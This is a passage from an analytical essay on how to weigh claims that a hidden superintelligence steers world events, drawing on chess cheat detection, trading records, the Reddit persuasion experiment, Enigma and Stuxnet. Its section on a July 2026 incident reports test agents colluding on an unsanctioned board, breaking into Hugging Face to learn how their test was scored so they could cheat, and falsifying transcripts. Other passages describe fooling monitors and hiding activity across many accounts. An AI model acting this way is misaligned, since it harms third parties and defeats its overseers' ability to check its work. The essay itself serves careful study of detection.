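The table assumes that a cheat is certain to reach the score in each row. If only one cheat in ten would reach 4, the odds in that row are ten times lower. The 1 in 31,574 is already the rate at which honest players reach 4, so low sensitivity doesn't reduce it further. This contradicts Regan's argument that low sensitivity cancels out because an honest player would also be less likely to reach 4.

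Under FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024), the world chess federation presumes cheating above a z of 5 in person or 4.25 online if there is no other evidence. With other evidence, such as a phone in the player's pocket, it accepts a z of 2.5 as support. The thresholds have to be high partly because so many people play. Regan estimates that prize-giving events produce nearly 100,000 results a year, so about three honest players a year should reach a z of 4 or more by luck. His 2023 screening found the equivalent of a z of 5 for a player rated in the 1400s who had scored only 4 points out of 9.

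The expected number of matches also depends on the positions. If our player's games contained many forced moves, it might be 56 instead of 50, and 70 matches would give a z of only about 2.8. Regan therefore uses a quick test to decide whom to examine, and a slower one, which calculates *r* for each position, to reach a judgement.

### A few moves per game

A chess player can cheat without copying an engine on every move. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) had the engine Stockfish play against itself, limited to the strength of a player just past the beginner stage. A full-strength version could choose some of White's moves. With a win counted as 1 and a draw as a half, White averaged 0.515 without help, 0.705 with one well-timed move and 0.822 with two. Five moves at random points raised the average only to 0.585, so they helped less than one well-timed move. These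 were games between programs, and the benefit to a human might differ.

Suppose that our 2100-rated player takes two engine moves in each of four games, and that an honest player with the same rating would find each of those moves a quarter of the time. The eight moves add only six matches on average, since the player would have found two of them anyway. The expected z rises from 0 to 1.2, which about one honest player in nine exceeds by luck. If the cheating continued at this rate, z would typically reach 2.4 after 16 games and 5 after about 70, so an investigator who waited for enough games would catch this player.

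A more careful cheat could also play six moves that the engine ranks second in positions where the best move is easy to find. The total is then back to 50 and z is back to 0, however many games the cheat plays. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, prove the general point. The z-score depends on how many engine moves a player found, and swapping which positions they found them in leaves it unchanged. (FIDE also counts the size of a player's mistakes, so the cheat would have to keep that average normal as well.)

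Turk and Polson propose checking the order of events instead. An honest player's moves get worse when the position becomes difficult, while a cheat's tend to get better just afterwards. In simulated matches of up to 60 games, with at most a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the test caught 98 per cent of blatant cheats, half of them within 14 games. It also caught 46 per cent of moderate cheats, but hardly any of the subtlest.

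Human cases raise the same difficulty. After Magnus Carlsen, then the top player, accused Hans Niemann of cheating in 2022, Regan examined Niemann's recent play and found it within the expected range for his rating. According to Time, Regan did not think this exonerated Niemann, who had admitted some past cheating but disputed the accusations. A superintelligence would be harder to catch than any human, because it could run every published test on its own moves before playing them.

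### Ten lucky traders in ten thousand

Suppose 10,000 people trade shares without skill, each with an even chance of beating the market in a given year. The chance that a particular trader beats it ten years in a row is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so we should expect about ten of them to do so by luck. Among a million traders, we should expect nearly a thousand. Trading costs would lower these numbers, but someone who searches a large trading site for perfect records will probably find some.

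A person can manufacture a record of correct bets without being able to predict the market. Suppose someone opens 1,024 accounts. Each year, half of the accounts that have been right so far bet that the market will rise, and the other half bet that it will fall. After ten years, one account will have made ten correct bets. Before drawing any conclusion from an anonymous trader's success, we need to know how many accounts there were to choose from.

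Some trading records are too good to be explained by luck. The Medallion fund, which belongs to a company founded by the mathematician Jim Simons, earned about 66 per cent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, according to the journalist Gregory Zuckerman. One of the company's leaders told a friend that it was right on only 50.75 per cent of its trades. If the trades were independent bets of equal size, that success rate would be only 0.15 standard deviations above chance over 100 trades, too little to detect, but 15 standard deviations above chance over a million.

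The Medallion fund's returns don't require a hidden superintelligence. Many of its employees are mathematicians and physicists who look for statistical patterns in prices, and it was making money long before anyone could have built a modern AI system. Its record shows that people with ordinary computers can do at least this well, and we don't know how much better they could do. An anonymous account that earned 40 per cent a year could belong to another group of mathematicians, to someone with inside information, or to a fraud like Bernard Madoff, who reported steady profits on trades that never took place.

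A hidden superintelligence that needed money could also earn it without a remarkable trading record. To make $1 billion a year, it could spread its trading over 10,000 accounts holding $1 million each. Each account would need to earn 10 per cent, an ordinary return in a good year for shares. An exchange or a regulator might notice that the accounts were acting together, but outsiders couldn't, because the records that would link the accounts are confidential.

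### Flawless code and new theorems

When the LessWrong poster made the list, a single account that published several large, clean pieces of code a day looked suspicious. Such an account is now easy to explain, because anyone with an AI subscription can fill a repository faster than any human programmer could. *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that AI was producing three quarters of Google's new code by April 2026, up from half the previous autumn, with engineers approving the results. *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (Ghosh, 2026) reports that by June, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the new code Anthropic put into use.

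The same is true of mathematics. OpenAI estimated that finding the ten results it announced in August 2026 took about $2,000 of computing at its public prices for another model. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026), so the model solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, and the average result took about three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro.

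The model was superhuman in speed and range, but it still made mistakes. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated the argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. A computer can check many of the other proofs, so nobody has to trust the model or OpenAI about those.

An anonymous stream of correct proofs would have been astonishing ten years ago, but now it would suggest that somebody had access to a model like OpenAI's. Publicly known models have passed the best humans at much of this work, so a proof could be a sign of a hidden superintelligence only if those models could not find it either. This standard changes every few months, since a proof that no public model can find in December may be easy for the models of the following summer. A proof that is still out of reach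 three years later would be interesting, although a brilliant human might have found it.

Outsiders could judge such results better if they knew more about what the laboratories' internal models can do. Constantin reports that in September an advisory group of mathematicians asked the laboratories to stop testing hard problems on private models, and to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. If the laboratories did this, an anonymous proof far beyond their published record would be stronger evidence of an unknown system than it is today.

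### Persuasion on r/changemyview

Persuasion matters more for steering events than games or theorems do, and AI has already influenced people this way without their knowledge. On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used the forum to find out how persuasive AI is. From November 2024 to March 2025, dozens of accounts posted comments that AI had written and the researchers had reviewed (Willison, 2025, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*).

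In a secret AI persuasion experiment on Reddit, bots often posted as invented people. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. According to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, a second AI read the earlier posts of the people the bots were answering and guessed their age, race, gender, location and politics so that the bots could adapt their arguments.

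The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a forum with 3.8 million members. In a first draft of their results, the researchers found that these comments earned deltas, which users award when a comment changes their view, three to six times as often as human comments. This may overstate how persuasive AI argument is. The invented life stories probably helped, a delta doesn't show that the change of mind lasted, and people who visit this forum, unlike most voters, have volunteered to be argued with.

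Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that the researchers told the moderators about the experiment as a planned step in the study. Neither the moderators nor Reddit had exposed it. The moderators then told the members and said they thought the experiment was wrong. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" in a statement quoted in Vice's *AI Chatbots Just Ran a Mind-Control Experiment on Reddit*, and the company prepared legal demands. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning. The main objections were that nobody had agreed to take part and that some people had confided in survivors and counsellors who did not exist.

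Anyone could count the deltas, but the bots would stand out clearly only to an investigator who knew which accounts belonged together. Suppose that an ordinary comment has a 3 per cent chance of earning a delta and a bot's comment has a 12 per cent chance. (These figures are invented, but their ratio is within the range that the researchers found.) A bot that posts 50 comments will earn about six deltas. About one in 270 ordinary members who post as often would do as well by luck, so on a large forum the bot would be one of many successful debaters. All 1,700 bot comments together would earn about 204 deltas instead of the expected 51, which is far too many to put down to luck (z ≈ 22).

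The experiment makes modest steering by a hidden program more believable, since a small team did something similar for four months with the software of 2024. It also means that finding no hidden persuaders on such forums is weak evidence that there are none. It isn't evidence of anything superhuman, because people with ordinary commercial software can produce the same effect.

### What world politics lacks

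Go players recognised Master as an AI, and chess investigators can catch careless cheats, because they know how well the best humans play and can see many moves. Chess investigators can also use an engine to check what a cheat would have played. Someone looking for a hidden superintelligence in world politics has much less of each kind of evidence.

Nobody knows how good a human can be at politics. There is no rating for skill at winning elections or starting wars, and no one has measured how often the best possible human strategist would succeed. A party that won five close elections in a row might just have a better campaign manager.

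There are also few observations. Suppose a hidden mind has an enormous influence on close elections, raising the chance that the candidate it prefers will win from 50 to 75 per cent. After *n* elections, the expected z is 0.5 × √*n*, so reaching the chess threshold of 5 takes 100 close elections. A country that votes every four years would take four centuries to hold that many. If there are ten close national elections a year around the world, ten years would be enough, but only for someone who had written down the mind's preferred candidate in each election beforehand.

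The most serious problem is that we have no model of what a hidden superintelligence would do. A chess investigator can run Stockfish on any position and compare its move with the player's, but we have no program that could predict which side a superintelligence would support in a border dispute.

Some narrower political claims are easier to test. The claim about local votes on data centres states a goal and covers a long series of votes that can be counted. But without an estimate of the most that people could achieve, even a result five standard deviations from the expected one wouldn't distinguish a superintelligence from a well-funded lobbying firm.

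Forecasting is the nearest political equivalent to Master's games. Forecasting tournaments score people on hundreds of questions about wars, elections and treaties, so we know how well the best humans do. If an anonymous account did far better for several years, that would be good evidence of either superhuman prediction or inside information. If most of its success came from events that nobody else expected, we should also ask whether its owner was causing them. The absence of such an account wouldn't rule out a hidden superintelligence, which could make the same forecasts without entering a tournament.

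## How concealed operations have been found or missed

No hidden superintelligence has been confirmed, but other hidden causes have turned out to be real. With the Enigma cipher, the Stuxnet worm and the OpenAI agents of July 2026, the people affected noticed something was wrong before they knew why, and had to decide what to suspect. Enigma is the strongest reason not to dismiss claims about hidden causes too quickly.

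### A cipher that Germany trusted

In the Second World War, the German armed forces relied heavily on Enigma, a cipher machine whose settings changed daily. Polish mathematicians began breaking it in the 1930s. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read German air force messages from 1940 and naval ones from June 1941, using machines that searched for each day's settings. The Allies called the resulting intelligence Ultra and had to use it without revealing its source.

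Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley Park and became the official historian of British wartime intelligence, described the cover stories that hid British codebreaking in a talk, *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1993). Before the British sank a supply ship bound for North Africa, they sent an aeroplane or submarine to sight it and send a report that the enemy would intercept. The Germans and Italians concluded that Britain had 400 submarines and a huge reconnaissance force on Malta, when it had 25 submarines and three aeroplanes. The cover story hid the codebreaking but implied a fleet sixteen times its real size, which the enemy could have checked against what they knew of British shipyards.

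In the Atlantic, the British mostly used Ultra to steer convoys around German submarines (U-boats), and no sighting could explain why a convoy had changed course. Hinsley (1992) said that U-boats sank 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to June 1941, but an average of 120,000 a month in the rest of the year, even though more of them were at sea. To give the Germans an explanation for the drop, the British told their pilots to say, if captured and questioned, that Allied radar could detect a submerged U-boat from hundreds of miles away.

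### What the German navy noticed

Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, noticed that his patrol lines were missing convoys. In a war log entry reproduced by U-boat Archive and probably written in late November 1941, his headquarters noted that single boats still came across convoys. But patrol lines, in which many boats spread out across a convoy's expected route, had found only one convoy that a single boat had not already reported. "Coincidence it cannot be," the headquarters wrote. It listed four ways the British might have learned where the lines were: a leak, deciphered messages, a combination of sightings and radio bearings, or radar. It dismissed deciphering as "out of the question", on the authority of the Naval War Staff, and admitted that the possibilities it had listed didn't explain the failures.

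This was good evidence, because better radar should have helped convoys avoid single boats too. An enemy who was reading the orders for the patrol lines, or who had a spy at headquarters, would steer around the lines but sometimes run into a boat travelling alone. The pattern therefore suggested that orders were leaking, but not how.

Dönitz had already asked the Naval War Staff to investigate. The Naval Submarine League's *U-Boat Crypto Security, October, 1941*, a digest of research by the historian Timothy Mulligan, describes the report Dönitz received on 24 October. The staff had picked out four suspicious cases and looked for the most probable source of each.

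| What the staff had to explain | What they preferred to believe |
|---|---|
| A British message located U-boats heading for the South Atlantic under radio silence | The boats had used their radios earlier, off Spain, and one had sunk a tanker |
| A British submarine surprised U-boats at a remote refuelling point | It was checking places where U-boats might refuel, since a real trap would have needed more than one submarine |
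| The British had captured a supply ship and a U-boat, perhaps with an Enigma machine | Both crews had had time to destroy the most important codebooks |
| British shipping orders seemed to allow for the U-boats' patrol areas | The British had combined sightings, radio bearings and excellent staff work |

Each of these explanations is reasonable, but it was a mistake to accept all four without asking how likely they were to be true together. If the four events were independent, and each was three times as likely with a broken cipher as without one, together they multiplied the odds of a broken cipher by 81.

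That figure is too high because the staff had picked the most suspicious events out of many, much as a believer in a hidden mind picks out wars. The convoys allow a fairer count. According to the Naval Submarine League, all 15 Allied convoys in October 1941 evaded the patrol lines. To use invented rates, suppose a line would find one convoy in five if the cipher were secure, but only one in twenty if the British were reading its orders. The chance of missing all 15 is then 3.5 per cent with a secure cipher and 46 per cent with a broken one, a likelihood ratio of about 13.

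### Why the inquiries kept clearing Enigma

Dönitz raised the question again in February 1943, and the staff again told him that the cipher was safe. The historian Rebecca Ratcliff has studied these inquiries. Her *Delusions of Intelligence* describes German experts blaming every other possible source of leaks, including their own radio operators. Her *Search for Security* concludes that the navy's investigators used flawed methods and refused to take rather obvious signs seriously.

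According to Napoleon vs Wellington's *Did ULTRA win the Second World War?* (2020), a blog article that draws on historians of the subject, the investigators never tried to break real radio traffic, which was the worst flaw in their tests. They relied instead on artificial conditions and on statistics about the cipher. Enigma had far too many possible settings for anyone to try them all, but the British didn't need to. They exploited operators' errors and cases where the Germans had sent the same message in several ciphers.

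The inquiries were far less likely to detect a broken cipher than they seemed. Suppose Dönitz began with a 30 per cent suspicion that the cipher was broken, and thought a specialist inquiry had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a break. When the inquiry cleared the cipher, he should have lowered his suspicion to about 8 per cent. If the real chance of detection was 10 per cent, he should have lowered it only to about 28 per cent.

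The Germans also had direct evidence that someone had broken Enigma before. *Der Fall WICHER*, Meyer's article for a US National Security Agency journal, describes how they found decrypted messages after conquering Poland in 1939. Their cryptographers reasoned that reading the cipher would have taken a special machine or long work on punched-card equipment, and doubted that the Poles had gone to so much trouble. The army fixed one weakness and dropped the matter. The navy apparently never heard about it. When an Allied prisoner later mentioned a very large collection of punched-card machines that the British and Americans ran jointly, nobody followed up.

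Germany's best chance to discover that the Allies were reading its U-boat messages came in August 1943. Between the 3rd and the 11th, by Meyer's account, Allied forces turned up at every U-boat rendezvous at sea. On the 10th, German intelligence passed on a report from a Swiss-American source in the US Navy Department, who said that the Allies were reading all the orders to U-boats. *Naval Enigma compromise and the spy* (2014) reproduces the message from the archives. The navy's security department answered that continuous reading was out of the question, but that the enemy might have captured cipher material from a sunken U-boat. It ordered all boats to alter their settings by a secret keyword. This gave little protection even against an enemy who had captured the old settings. According to a wartime history quoted in the same article, such an enemy would need to try only 8 arrangements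 of the machine's wheels and 26 of its plugs, or 208 combinations, compared with about 47 million billion if the settings had been completely new.

In the same month, the navy forbade U-boats to use their radar-warning receivers, fearing that Allied aircraft were homing in on their radiation. OP-20-G's *Technical Intelligence From Allied Communications Intelligence*, a US Navy history, says that the Germans had also suspected infra-red detectors over the summer and had covered U-boats in special paint to defeat them. Both suspicions were wrong, but Allied aircraft did have a new radar, on a wavelength that the German receivers couldn't pick up. Radar was a hard explanation to give up because it did account for some of the losses, though not for enemies who kept arriving at secret meeting points in mid-ocean.

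A simple experiment could have distinguished between these explanations. One officer could have invented a rendezvous at an empty spot, enciphered the order without telling anyone, and had a U-boat watch from a distance. If Allied aircraft had arrived, neither radar nor a spy at headquarters could easily have explained their arrival. If none had come, the result would have been weaker evidence, because the Allies didn't act on every message they read.

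After heavy convoy losses in March 1943, the Allies examined their own naval cipher, correctly concluded that the Germans were reading it, and replaced it in June. According to Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), a review of Ratcliff's book, the Allies had set up teams to attack their own ciphers. The German navy gave a similar task to a young lieutenant, Hans-Joachim Frowein, only in 1944. Within a few months he had shown that a codebreaker could solve the U-boats' version of Enigma by correctly guessing a short stretch of a message (25 letters in one account, 50 in Meyer's), but by then it was too late to replace the machine.

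Dönitz's suspicion came from the pattern itself, but the proof came from a book published in Britain in 1974, 33 years after the British first read his messages. As late as 1970, Heinz Bonatz, the former head of the German navy's codebreaking service, argued that the Allies would never have kept quiet about such a triumph. About 7,000 people worked at Bletchley Park in early 1944. If all of them knew the secret, Grimes's formula, with his preferred leak rate, gives it an even chance of lasting from 1945 to 1970. The silence should therefore only have halved Bonatz's odds that the Allies had broken Enigma, but he took it as proof that they hadn't.

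### Normal readings at Natanz

Stuxnet was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, that targeted Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. The plant separates uranium in thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges controlled by small industrial computers, and Stuxnet took over some of those computers. The earliest known version closed valves so that pressure built up inside the centrifuges. A later version, which spread from June 2009, made the centrifuges spin too fast and, weeks afterwards, slowed them almost to a standstill. The operators saw nothing unusual on their screens. The early version recorded 21 seconds of real sensor readings and replayed them in a loop during an attack.

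The staff could see that centrifuges were breaking. Within a few months around the end of 2009, they removed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000. But the machines were an old and unreliable design, and Iran expected to replace about a tenth of them a year, or about 225 every three months. A thousand failures are far too many to be bad luck if each machine fails independently, but one bad batch of parts or a faulty power supply could break hundreds at once. Like the missing convoys, the failures showed that there was a common cause but not what it was.

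In June 2010 Sergey Ulasen, who worked for VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, was trying to find out why a customer's computers in Iran kept crashing and restarting. He found the Stuxnet worm on them, but he wasn't investigating centrifuges and didn't know what the worm was for. Over the next few months, researchers at the security company Symantec and Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, worked out that it attacked only a particular arrangement of equipment, which matched the one at Natanz. That November, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad acknowledged that software had caused problems with some of Iran's centrifuges.

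Symantec later discovered that someone had submitted a copy of the early version to a public virus-scanning service in November 2007. The worm had therefore existed for at least two and a half years before Ulasen found it, and in that time nobody had recognised the submitted copy.

Checking the control-room readings at Natanz had almost no chance of revealing the sabotage, because the Stuxnet worm supplied the readings. An engineer who didn't know this would have put the chance at perhaps 90 per cent. Listening to a centrifuge up close would have been a better test, since the worm couldn't fake the sound. According to the journalist David Sanger, the Iranians came to distrust their instruments so much that they posted people inside the plant to report by radio what they saw.

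Stuxnet was well hidden at Natanz but not elsewhere. By September 2010 it had infected about 100,000 computers, most of which had nothing to do with uranium. If each infected computer had a 1 in 50,000 chance of leading to someone who understood what was on it, the chance of exposure would be 0.2 per cent with 100 infected computers and 86 per cent with 100,000.

### Seven hundred agents and one break-in

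In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone. After the test went wrong, OpenAI let investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two outside research organisations, examine what had happened. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face.

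The first message on that board dates from the evening of 8 July. The attack ran from 9 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) reports that one agent was inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days before the main assault. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had caught an intrusion by an autonomous AI system, but it didn't know whose system it was. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it with the break-in the next day, and made this public on the 21st.

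Hugging Face uses a language model to sort routine security signals from important ones, and SecurityBrief UK reports that several signals, taken together, exposed the intrusion. The agents had made detection easier by trying so many things. Fortune counts 17,600 actions, most of which failed. If each action had only a 1 in 5,000 chance of raising an alarm that somebody understood, the chance of at least one such alarm would be 97 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent for an agent that needed only 20 actions.

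Earlier that summer, METR (2026) had reported that AI companies' monitoring caught many harmful acts by agents, but that its quality varied and that agents could disable or fool it. Before the attack, a fair estimate of the chance of catching one like it within two weeks might have been about even. OpenAI noticed the break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it, even though OpenAI ran the agents and kept their records.

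The message board may have been less visible than the attack. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, reports OpenAI's statement that agents had used other unsanctioned boards during training since May. If nobody at OpenAI recognised those boards at the time, agents communicated unnoticed for about two months, whereas Hugging Face discovered the attack within about a week.

Wijk and colleagues worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which recorded what individual agents had done and how they had reasoned. Some agents had tried to falsify these records, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false entries. The investigators saw only small, easily spotted falsifications and found no case in which an agent had altered the master copies. The agents were mostly trying to fool the program they thought would mark their work, and only rarely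 seemed motivated to deceive people. Their quick exposure is therefore weak evidence of how long an AI trying to hide from people would go undetected.

The Decoder had described the break-in as an attempt to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the records that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat on tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. Hugging Face's logs could show which files and passwords the agents had reached, but not why they wanted them. Anyone who infers a hidden mind's goal from its effects, without access to its reasoning, could easily make a similar mistake.

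The investigation covered only the week to 13 July, and a small part of the agents' communication was missing from the data. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

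### Operations that never came to light

These secrets lasted 33 years, at least two and a half years, and about a week. The average of the three is no guide to how long secrets last, because the best-kept ones are missing from the record. Short-lived secrets are also underrepresented, which biases the average the other way. Historians write books about Enigma partly because the secret lasted so long, while a plot that collapses in its first week may leave only a line in a security log.

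The number of known operations can't tell us how many remain unknown either. If people have exposed a share *d* of all such operations, then

operations still hidden = operations known × (1 − *d*) ÷ *d*.

Twenty known operations are consistent with another 20 still hidden if *d*, the share of operations that have been discovered, is 50 per cent, or with another 380 if *d* is 5 per cent.

Two independent searches can be used to estimate how many incidents both missed. For example, one team might look for unsanctioned AI activity in network records and find 30 incidents, while another reads agents' transcripts and finds 20, with 10 incidents on both lists. The second team found a third of the first team's incidents, so it has probably found about a third of all incidents, which puts the total at about 60. Together the teams have found 40 and missed about 20. METR has already documented dozens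 of incidents at the major AI companies and wants the companies to log them systematically, according to The Decoder. Such logs would make estimates like this possible. But the method assumes that every incident is equally easy to find, so the estimate would leave out an agent good enough to evade both teams.

Mistaken suspicions are also mostly missing from the record, since few people write up a plot that turned out not to exist, but the German navy's files preserve some. Dönitz worried about his ciphers in April 1941, apparently without cause, five months before he was right to worry. In 1943 his staff correctly suspected that the Allies had some hidden advantage, but their theories about infra-red detectors and radiation from the receivers were both wrong. So even when a hidden cause exists, most of the specific theories about it can be wrong.

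### What carries over to a hidden AI

The Enigma and Stuxnet cases show that a hidden cause can do serious damage for years while competent people investigate and find nothing. A clean report on an AI laboratory or a power grid is therefore evidence against a hidden cause only to the extent that the test used could have detected one.

The July attack supports the more specific conclusion that AI agents can organise themselves in large numbers, for a purpose nobody gave them, without their developer noticing for days. A claim that some company's agents are doing something similar today, on a modest scale, would therefore not be extraordinary. But the agents in the July attack ran on their developer's computers, left tens of thousands of messages behind, and were trying to pass a test.

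None of these cases makes it more likely that a superintelligence exists, because each hidden cause was of a kind people already knew about. Germany was at war with Britain and was reading British ciphers, Iran had enemies with skilled programmers, and OpenAI had started the agents itself. The people affected also had specific anomalies to explain: convoys that patrol lines kept missing, centrifuges that broke too often, or alarms in a security log. Someone who suspects that a hidden mind is behind world events rarely has a similar count of what happened to compare with what should have happened.

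The difference in priors matters most. If Dönitz had started with a 20 per cent suspicion that the British were reading his messages, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 13 would have raised it to 76 per cent, enough to justify replacing the cipher. Equally strong evidence for a human-made hidden superintelligence would raise its probability from the sample prior of 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 770.

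## Deciding whether a particular claim deserves attention

A claim with a probability of 1 in 770 is almost certainly false, but it might still be worth an afternoon's checking. That depends on how probable the claim is, what we would gain by knowing the answer, and whether any check could settle it. A rumour that a colleague used a chatbot to write a speech is worth a phone call, because people often do this and the colleague may admit it. The claim that a hidden superintelligence steers world events starts out far less probable and would take far more work to check, so it should meet stricter conditions before we investigate it.

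### Five conditions

1. The claimant states the mind's goal and abilities, on grounds other than the event in question. Without such grounds, the claimant can fit a goal to any event afterwards.
2. Somebody recorded a prediction before the event. A dated email to a sceptical friend is enough, if the friend also keeps the failures. Someone who makes twenty predictions, each with a 1 in 20 chance of coming true by luck, has a 64 per cent chance of at least one success.
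3. The agent would have a footprint that somebody could look for, such as payments, account logs or rented machines. If there is nowhere to look, paying attention to the claim can only mean thinking about it more.
4. Separate lines of evidence point to the same agent. Suppose electricity records, bank transfers and a former employee all lead to one warehouse in Ohio. Each may have an innocent explanation, but three innocent explanations would have to hold at once and happen to involve the same warehouse.
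5. The ordinary rivals do clearly worse. These include chance, mistakes, human plans and known software. The claim has to beat the best of them, which may not be the official account.

A claim deserves attention only if it states the superintelligence's goal and abilities, points to observable traces of its actions, and concerns events that ordinary explanations fail to account for. The lower the claim's prior probability, the worse those explanations must fail. With the sample prior of 1 in 10,000, a likelihood ratio of 100 would raise the probability to only about 1 in 100, which justifies a serious look but not belief.

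A recorded prediction and separate lines of evidence strengthen a claim, but it can deserve a first look without them. Dönitz was right to ask for an inquiry into his ciphers, even though he had not written down a prediction before he began to suspect them. A prediction becomes essential when the claimant has guessed the goal from past events, because only new events can then test the guess.

### An AI behind the data-centre boom

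Suppose someone claims that an AI is steering the data-centre boom because it benefits from it. The boom is large. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese account of the same count, divides the total into $1.3 trillion for leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases. Alphabet's commitments alone exceeded $1 trillion, nearly eight times its figure a year earlier. The total includes some spending outside data centres, such as some of Meta's consumer devices and some content licences, and some of the leases run for 30 years.

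Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) describes a separate count from August, in which Morgan Stanley found that seven companies had kept about $3 trillion in commitments off their balance sheets. The companies also had an estimated $770 billion in debt and leases on their balance sheets.

A believer can point out that some of this spending looks irrational and fairly ask why anyone would do it. When the largest companies announced their plans for 2026, four of them lost more than $660 billion in market value (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). Alphabet and Meta, two of the most profitable companies in the world, are now spending more cash than they take in. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both thought the industry had created an investment bubble, yet both had committed to huge spending.

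Rivalry is enough to explain why companies would keep building even if their chief executives call it a bubble. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to build. If both build, each loses $10 billion on surplus capacity. If only one builds, it takes the market and gains $50 billion, while the other loses $40 billion. If neither builds, nothing changes. Each company does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and lose $10 billion, even if their chief executives foresee the loss.

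People who follow the industry describe it in similar terms. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) called it "a game of leapfrog", and Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026) attributes the spending to companies' efforts to dominate a new market. The Irish Times' *Will the US’s gigantic $3.8tn bet on AI backfire?* (2026) adds the American wish to get ahead of China as another motive.

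Expected profit explains much of the rest. Shareholders are nervous, but the companies have plans for earning the money back, and Oracle has told investors it expects to have cash left over again by 2028. Investors also put large sums into the early internet, when no AI existed that could have gained from it.

Rivalry and hoped-for profits like these should produce a boom of about this size whether or not a hidden AI wants one, so the boom is almost no evidence for the AI. The Inquirer notes that the boom has also brought business to trucking firms, which nobody suspects of arranging it. The AI's supposed goal has independent support, but the claim includes no account of how the AI influences anyone, no trace to look for and no prediction except that building will continue.

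Companies may well use AI assistants to help forecast demand for computing, and a version of the claim in which these assistants exaggerate demand because they favour more data centres would deserve a check. Researchers could give an assistant the same sales figures twice, labelled once as demand for computing and once as demand for refrigerated warehouses, and compare the forecasts. If the computing forecasts were consistently higher across many pairs, the researchers would have found a bias worth worrying about, although it might come from optimistic articles in the training data rather than from a preference for more data centres.

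### The tariff formula of April 2025

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced new tariffs on most of the world and held up a chart of the rates that other countries supposedly charged the United States. That evening the journalist James Surowiecki worked out where the rates came from. The Washington Examiner's *Did ChatGPT write US tariff policy?* (2025) gives his example of Indonesia. The United States had a trade deficit of $17.9 billion with Indonesia and imported $28 billion of its goods, and 17.9 ÷ 28 is 64 per cent, the rate on the chart. The new American tariff was half that rate.

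The administration replied with a more impressive formula:

rate = trade deficit ÷ (ε × φ × imports).

The Greek letters stand for how strongly imports respond to prices and how strongly prices respond to tariffs. Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025) points out that officials had set them at 4 and 0.25, which multiply to 1, so they don't change the result. Confino's *Trump's tariff numbers appear to have been calculated* (2025) says the simple division worked for every country on the list.

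People then asked chatbots for an easy way to set such tariffs. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all suggested a version of the same division, according to a Verge report that Fortune (2025) quotes. Alpert (2025), at the University of Melbourne, published screenshots of ChatGPT doing so. Many people concluded that a chatbot had written American trade policy.

The resemblance between the tariff formula and the chatbots' answers is weaker evidence than it looks. In one widely shared prompt, which DESIblitz reproduces, the user asked how to put the US on "even playing fields when it comes to trade deficit" and told the chatbot to set a minimum of 10 per cent. A question about trade deficits will probably get an answer that uses them. In addition, some of the replies that the Washington Examiner treats as matches divide the deficit by total trade instead of imports, which would have given Indonesia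 47 per cent rather than 64.

The official response did not help. On 6 April a CBS interviewer asked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, whether AI had generated the list, since it included the Heard and McDonald Islands, which have no permanent human population. Fox News' *CBS host presses Trump Commerce Secretary on tariff policies* reports that Lutnick laughed the question off at first. CBS News' *Howard Lutnick says AI wasn't used to calculate Trump's tariffs* reports that he denied it. He explained the islands' inclusion by saying "there are no countries left off", but Russia was not on the list.

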